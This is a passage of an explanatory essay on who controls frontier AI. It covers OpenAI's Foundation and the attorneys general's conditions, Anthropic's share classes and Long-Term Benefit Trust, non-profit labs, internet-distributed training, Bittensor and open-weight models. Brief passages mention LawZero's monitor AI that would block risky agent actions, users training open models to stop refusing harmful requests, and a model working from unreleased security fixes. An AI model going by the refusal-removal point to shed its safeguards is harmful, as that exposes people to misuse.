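The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a signed memorandum, and Delaware secured similar ones. The main conditions are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
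- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own powers.
- The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

These are stronger than anything in the 2019 announcement because a court can enforce them, but they have gaps. The notice rule gives California time to object or sue but no automatic veto, and the Foundation's board can give up the special shares its control depends on.

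When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The memorandum requires yearly training to remind them that their duties are to the mission, and the company's own compliance chief helps provide it. Delaware wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation on the same terms in September 2026.

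Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably one attempt, though it failed. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the conditions are better than the earlier proposals but says outsiders can hardly judge how well they work, because OpenAI has to publish so little. Altman or his delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release.

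Delaware's attorney general represented the public in the negotiations, because the office represents a charity's beneficiaries and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, about 8 billion people. The attorney general is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. He wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed and the for-profit company dismantled. Ruwitch (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the non-profit up to $150 billion.

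On 18 May 2026, after about two hours' deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. As The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed too late* points out, the jury did not reject his main argument. So no court has decided whether founders may turn a charity's research into a business on this scale. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competing AI company.

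### OpenAI's Foundation in late 2026

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to future shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

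The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it granted about $41 million, or 0.02% of its assets, to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, the foundation approved another $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be over $8 billion.

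The slow start is partly understandable, since the Foundation is new and its wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, promised $25 billion to cure diseases and protect society against AI's risks. These may be excellent causes, but a few directors chose them without giving outsiders a vote.

A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. In June, Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed for one. Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman put the listing on hold in September, saying that safety had to come first. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI was also making heavy losses, which would have made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

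### Anthropic's public benefit corporation

Anthropic's founders made it a Delaware public benefit corporation, and it has never had a profit cap or a charity in charge. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue that purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as well as shareholders' profits.

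The public benefit corporation form is much better at protecting directors who want to put safety ahead of profit than at forcing other directors to do so. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose. Someone who lost a job to Claude, or whose bank account was emptied by a criminal using it, cannot sue under that law. Courts also defer to any reasonable balance between profit and public purpose chosen by informed directors with no conflict of interest.

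A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, and since 2020 Delaware has required only a simple majority of shareholders' votes to do so. Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had quietly dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders therefore added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose four of the company's seven directors. Until recently, ordinary shareholders and investors chose the other three.

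In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes five classes of shares. In the table, "general matters" means nearly everything shareholders vote on, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
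|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% on general matters, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

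Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company between them, but they control most general votes through a special share. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), that share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among Class A holders.

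Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, Kahn (2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company is not fully independent of it, even if they own no shares.

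Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the company's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. None of the four current trustees became known for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

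### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The trust has less power than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. To stop a dangerous release, they would need directors who agreed with them and who heard about the danger in time. Frazier found no explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board.

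The trustees have also been slow to use the power they have. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out that before the share sale their directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and, probably, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Their fourth seat was vacant from May until at least late October, which left the trust with three of six directors. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

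Employees can have the final say over one of the four seats. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the trust's directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees choose that person, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the stock exchange's rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

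The trustees and the founders can therefore count on three seats each, so the designated director has the deciding vote. This is why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But they also own shares whose price would fall if the board held back an important model, and OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest in 2023.

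Ordinary shareholders have much less chance of overruling anyone. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such power in the company's charter and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Public investors would probably need the founders' help anyway, because the founders hold 50.1% of general votes.

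### What the share sale changed

In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its IPO and a simultaneous private sale. That is about 900 times what OpenAI received in donations as a charity. Some buyers were also Anthropic's suppliers. Google invested $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares.

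None of these investors can outvote the founders, but a company can depend on suppliers that have no votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $131 billion before the sale. Even with the new money, it has less than a third of what it has promised to spend and will have to earn or raise the rest. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did.

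The best counterevidence is Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. But the contract at stake was worth at most $200 million, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in nearly that much every day.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, the same fraction that OpenAI offered the US government. Anthropic's 5% was worth about $70 billion at the sale price. Kahn reports that the fund will give to charities and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. If it helps them, it will reach some people for whom Sanders's equal payments would do little. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion.

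### Labs that stayed non-profit

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has never had shareholders. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and he and later his estate have paid for most of its work, on the order of $100 million a year. In August 2025 it also won $152 million over five years for open scientific models, about half from the US National Science Foundation and half, largely in equipment, from Nvidia.

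Ai2's OLMo models are more open than most open-weight models because Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. This lets other researchers study how a model acquires an ability or a fault. In March 2025 Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had scored higher on a set of common tests than GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model released eight months earlier.

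OLMo 2 was an impressive result for the money. Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the figure for Switzerland's Apertus. xAI used about 430 times as many operations as Ai2 to train Grok 4 later in 2025. A non-profit of Ai2's size can explain how language models work and give people a free one to adapt, but it cannot build the most capable one.

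LawZero, in Montreal, does not intend to join that race. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could check other AI systems. If an AI agent proposed to delete a company's files, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

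LawZero's early work consisted of research papers and designs, and nobody yet knows whether the method can keep up with much more capable agents. Bengio chose a non-profit structure to protect the research from governments as well as markets. This independence leaves LawZero with a budget of $30 million, which OpenAI spends in about three hours. Europe's new EFAI laboratory will also be non-profit, but with governments among its founders.

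Donors can also change their minds or die, and a laboratory with one main donor may be less independent than a company with thousands of shareholders. Neither Ai2 nor LawZero has had to choose between keeping its principles and raising $10 billion, because neither has tried to build anything that expensive. Their record shows that a lab can remain non-profit if its aims are affordable, but not that it could do so all the way to AGI.

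### Limits on profit and limits on control

Investors seem to accept limits on their votes much more readily than limits on their profits. OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years and was removed before it had cost anyone much. The non-profit kept its right to appoint the board in the same negotiations, and Anthropic's buyers paid $83 for shares with hardly any influence. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such technology companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, so investors have had little reason to regret giving up votes.

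The Foundation also kept its control because two attorneys general could insist on it, as OpenAI had started as a charity. OpenAI's first plan would have given that control away, and the company changed course only after they objected. Anthropic was never a charity, so no public official supervises its mission in the same way. If its founders, trustees and shareholders all agreed to weaken the trust, nobody could object on the public's behalf.

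Two companies are a small sample, and both were unusually attractive to investors. A struggling lab would have less power to set terms. The surviving limits have barely been tested in difficult cases, such as a board blocking a finished model while a competitor releases one just as good. They also give the public little direct say, because control went mostly to founders and to directors or trustees who choose their own successors.

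### Would public money be steadier?

A publicly funded laboratory would have no shareholders, so it would not need a cap on their returns. It would depend on politicians for money, and they can stop paying for reasons unrelated to the research. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress wanted to cut the deficit. CERN finished a similar machine, the Large Hadron Collider, partly because a treaty commits its members to pay and no single parliament could cancel it.

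Ai2, a more recent example, also receives public money. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, months before the foundation announced its grant to Ai2. Congress later kept most of the budget, but no laboratory could have planned a three-year training programme around that money with much confidence.

Investors and legislators would push a lab in different directions. Investors want a product that sells, and they offer the most money when a lab appears to be winning, which is when it might need to slow down. Legislators want results before an election and jobs in their districts. They might tolerate a delay for safety better than investors would, unless they had been told that China was about to win. The leaders of an AGI programme funded by yearly budgets would therefore be tempted to exaggerate both its progress and its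 rivals'. Legislators are at least accountable to voters, who can replace them, while hardly anyone can replace the founders of Anthropic.

A government could reduce the pressure by promising money for several years at once, or by giving the laboratory an endowment. A laboratory that drew 5% of its endowment annually would need $240 billion to spend $12 billion a year, which is about the proposed budget of a CERN for AI. That endowment would be nearly one and a half times the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, and the annual $12 billion would be only a fraction of what OpenAI spends. An endowed laboratory would depend on neither investors nor annual budgets, but its directors would be hardly more accountable to voters than Anthropic's trustees are.

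## How does decentralised development compare?

An endowed laboratory would still leave a few directors in charge of AGI. Supporters of decentralised development would rather have nobody in charge, but they use "decentralised" to mean three things. In distributed training, people combine computers in many places to train one model. Token networks pay contributors in a tradable digital currency. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run and adapt the models.

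A project can do one of these without the others. Alibaba, for example, trains its Qwen models in the ordinary way and publishes many of the weights.

### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, the chips in a data centre work on different pieces of text, and after every step they combine their results so that they all have the same weights. This requires very fast cables, and internet connections are much slower.

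A full copy of a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, so it takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, needed about 23 seconds of computing for each training step. The table combines these two figures.

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent training | Time spent sending | Share of time spent training |
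|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 160 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 160 seconds | 59% |
| 100 | 38 minutes | 160 seconds | 93% |
| 500 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 160 seconds | 99% |

Exchanging weights after every step would waste most of the chips' time, but exchanging them every few hundred steps would waste very little. Home connections are harder to use because sending one copy of the weights at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 44 minutes.

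Google DeepMind researchers showed that rare exchanges can work. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method with four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved and sends the changes.
4. The sites average the changes, update the shared model and begin again from it.

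Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.50. The average change is +0.03, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.53. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so it pushes the weight a little further if recent rounds moved it in the same direction.

In their test with eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues trained a model as good as one from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. But the method becomes less efficient with more sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training.

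### The largest runs over the internet

The largest finished run of this kind seems to be Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. To reduce communication even further, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, heavily rounded, and saved the remainder for later rounds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

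Anyone could join without permission, so Covenant AI needed a defence against cheats. A checking program tested whether a participant's changes improved the model, and whether they improved it more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Someone who had copied another participant's work would probably show no such difference, and would lose points. The program also limited the size of each contribution so that nobody could dominate the average.

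But joining required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point during the run.

Pluralis Research came closer to using ordinary people's computers. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips, trained the Pluralis-8B model in 40 days. A large model does not fit on a home computer, so Pluralis gave each machine a few of the model's layers, and the machines passed their results along a chain. The run was 63% as efficient as training on data-centre chips.

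The table estimates each run's compute using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and compares it with the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Who could take part | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
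| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably larger. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. Covenant-72B is still a big improvement on Consilience, which scored 24.2%, about the score expected from guessing.

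Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, and expects a shortage of willing contributors to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak, its volunteers' machines could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 needed in 2023. Bitcoin's network has far more equipment, worth about $30 billion, but the equipment's owners expect to make money from it.

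Large firms can also use these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could split a huge training run across a dozen sites if no single site had enough electricity. Google has developed a version of DiLoCo that copes better with chip failures. If 2.4 million chips each failed once a year, one would fail every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated such a system and found that splitting it into 16 loosely connected groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large firm that uses several sites and a community run "with no centralised point of control". Both use scattered machines, but the firm still decides what to train and keeps the weights.

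### Bittensor, a token network

Covenant AI paid its participants through Bittensor, a network that rewards AI work with a digital currency called TAO. In March 2026 Bittensor had 128 "subnets", each for a different task, such as running language models or generating images. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) put the total value of TAO at $3.4 billion and the daily rewards at about $1.2 million. Miners and validators each got 41% of the rewards, and the subnets' owners got 18%. Maymin co-owns a project on the network.

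The network creates new TAO to pay these rewards, so the money does not have to come from customers. At March's price, the new tokens were worth about $440 million a year, or 13% of the value of all TAO. Existing holders bear the cost, because each new token makes theirs a smaller part of the total. They may accept this if they expect Bittensor to become valuable, so rewards can continue for a long time even if nobody wants to buy the work.

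Rich holders dominate the network. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined almost two years of records from 64 subnets and found that the richest 1% of wallets typically held 90% of the TAO committed to a subnet. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together command a majority. Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their holdings (0.80–0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), while miners' rewards correlated only weakly with the quality scores for their work (0.10–0.30).

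Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its rules. They also found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Wallets are an imperfect guide to people, since one person can have many wallets and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers. But the new rules still favour capital. Maymin found that subnets that attract more investment receive more of the newly issued TAO.

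Ownership of similar decentralised projects is no more equal than share ownership worldwide. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) calculated Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token ownership in four large projects outside AI that let token holders vote. Bostrom estimated 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership, including people who own none. The token figures cover only holders, so they would be even higher if they included the rest of the world.

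Even a large TAO holder has little formal say over the network itself. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, there is no voting on the blockchain, and three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would add a vote by up to 32 reviewers, with half the seats going to the largest eligible holders and half to owners of highly priced subnets. The three key-holders would still have to approve every proposal first, and it would then take effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it. Bittensor's *Releases* did not list this system among the launches up to November 2026.

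In April 2026, a month after publishing its paper, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keys and of cutting off Covenant's rewards as punishment. Steeves replied without addressing the accusations, so it is hard to know how much of Dare's account is fair. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours. According to Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026), a company involved in Bittensor said that a "prominent subnet operator", evidently Covenant, had then sold many of its tokens.

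Bittensor's main contribution to frontier-style training is therefore a model comparable to one from 2023, and the team that built it has left. The network did show that strangers will contribute expensive chips to a shared model if someone pays them. A public programme could pay them in ordinary money rather than a new currency.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than anything trained over the internet. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. The overall gap may have grown since May, because Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November. It would also be larger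 if it included the leading firms' unreleased models.

A model that is a few months old can still do valuable work. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Downloading the best models is easier than running them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of that. But smaller models soon become good enough for many purposes. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on consumer chips were a year or less behind the best models.

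### Who pays for open weights?

Most of the best open-weight models come from companies because training is expensive and companies can profit from giving the models away. A cloud provider can charge for running the model, a lesser-known firm can use it to attract developers, and a chipmaker can sell the hardware it runs on. The Chinese government also supports its firms' open-weight strategy.

None of these reasons obliges a firm to publish its next model. If a firm took the lead, it might earn more by keeping its weights secret. People who had built services on its older models could keep using those models, but they would fall further behind each month unless another firm published a better one.

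Charitable donations pay for some alternatives. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. It publishes its code, data and experiments, including failed ones, as it works, so researchers can learn from its mistakes as well as from the finished model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writes that the project's staff grew from one to ten in a year. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, donated the computing power, and the main stage of training was due to end on 1 December.

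Huxiu's *535B大模型"直播"训练三个月* (2026) reports that Marin's training run would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips. If each chip rented for $4 an hour, three months would cost about $7 million, which OpenAI spends in roughly 45 minutes. The run uses more than five times as much computation as Covenant-72B's, but Grok 4's used about 185 times more than Marin's. Marin also depends on a donor whose company sells most of the world's AI chips.

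Governments could pay for open weights too, as Switzerland did with Apertus. A well-funded public programme could legally commit to keep publishing its weights, which a firm or donor is unlikely to do.

### Broad access, but nobody to answer for harm

| Test | Distributed training | Bittensor | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the gains? | Everyone, if the organisers publish the weights; otherwise whoever owns the model | Mostly large token holders | Users, and companies that sell chips and computing time |
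| Who can use the systems? | Anyone, if the organisers publish the weights | Depends on the subnet; anyone can download Covenant-72B | Anyone with enough chips or money to rent them |
| Who has a say? | Mainly the organisers, who choose the design and data | Three key-holders, and wealthy validators | The developer until release, then each user over their own copy |
| Who bears the harm? | Everyone, with many contributors to blame | Everyone, though holders also lose if the price falls | Everyone, usually with nobody to compensate them |

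Open weights give the widest access. A Kenyan hospital could adapt a model to Swahili medical records without asking anyone's permission, keep patients' data on its own machines, and have complete control of its copy. But nobody would share the profits with poor people, as a public wealth fund could, and the public would have no vote on whether the developer should release the model.

Pluralis hopes to give contributors a share of the profits by making them owners of the models they train. A student who lent a gaming computer would get a share, but someone with a thousand chips would get a much larger one, and people with no chips would get nothing.

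Decentralised development is weakest at preventing harm. OpenAI can close the accounts of criminals who use GPT-6.2 Astra, and it can change or withdraw the model. But if criminals run GLM 5.3 on their own machines, its developer, Z.ai, will probably never know. Z.ai could not recall the copies even if a court fined it, and users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM 5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, so users had no easy way to protect themselves. The developers can respond by sending out updates sooner, but nobody can update every copy of GLM 5.3.

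Distributed training could make it harder to know who is responsible for creating a model. Governments can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they would struggle to identify thousands of anonymous contributors in dozens of countries. Epoch AI warns that rules enforced through large data centres will not reach models trained over the internet. This is not yet a serious problem at the frontier, because models trained this way are far behind. Current runs also have organisers whom a court could question. Covenant AI chose its model's design and data, and participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company.

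### Does dispersal protect people from abuse?

Defenders reply that a central body is more dangerous because everyone depends on the people who run it. Dare says his company wants to prevent any single entity from controlling AI training. If a president took over a national laboratory, or a firm tripled its prices, people with open weights could keep using their own copies. Researchers could also study those copies for hidden loyalties without the developer's consent. Competition between several closed projects also gives some protection, but a government can pressure five firms much more easily than a million users.

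This is a strong reply to censorship, high prices and sudden withdrawal, which all depend on controlling other people's access. It is much weaker against harm that one person can do alone. Suppose a million people download a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to attempt mass murder. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Most such attempts would probably fail, and some of those people could have used another model. The calculation shows only that a very small proportion of bad users can matter when a model has very many users.

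Defenders of open weights argue that good users also have the model and outnumber bad ones. This argument holds up fairly well for software, since the same AI can find a flaw and help repair it. It may not hold up for biological weapons, because a new virus could spread faster than governments could make and distribute a vaccine.

Releasing model weights openly does not distribute the chips needed to run them. A state with a million chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a medium-sized model to watch its citizens, while a citizen with one computer might run a single copy. The citizen would be better off than with no model, but still far less powerful than the state. Older open models would also offer little protection against a closed project that used AI to speed up its own research.

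Developers can reduce some of the risk by delaying publication. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could fix their software, and an open-weight developer could do the same for six months before publishing a model. Six months would give browser makers time to patch many flaws, but it would not be long enough to prepare hospitals for a new disease, so some models might never be safe to publish.
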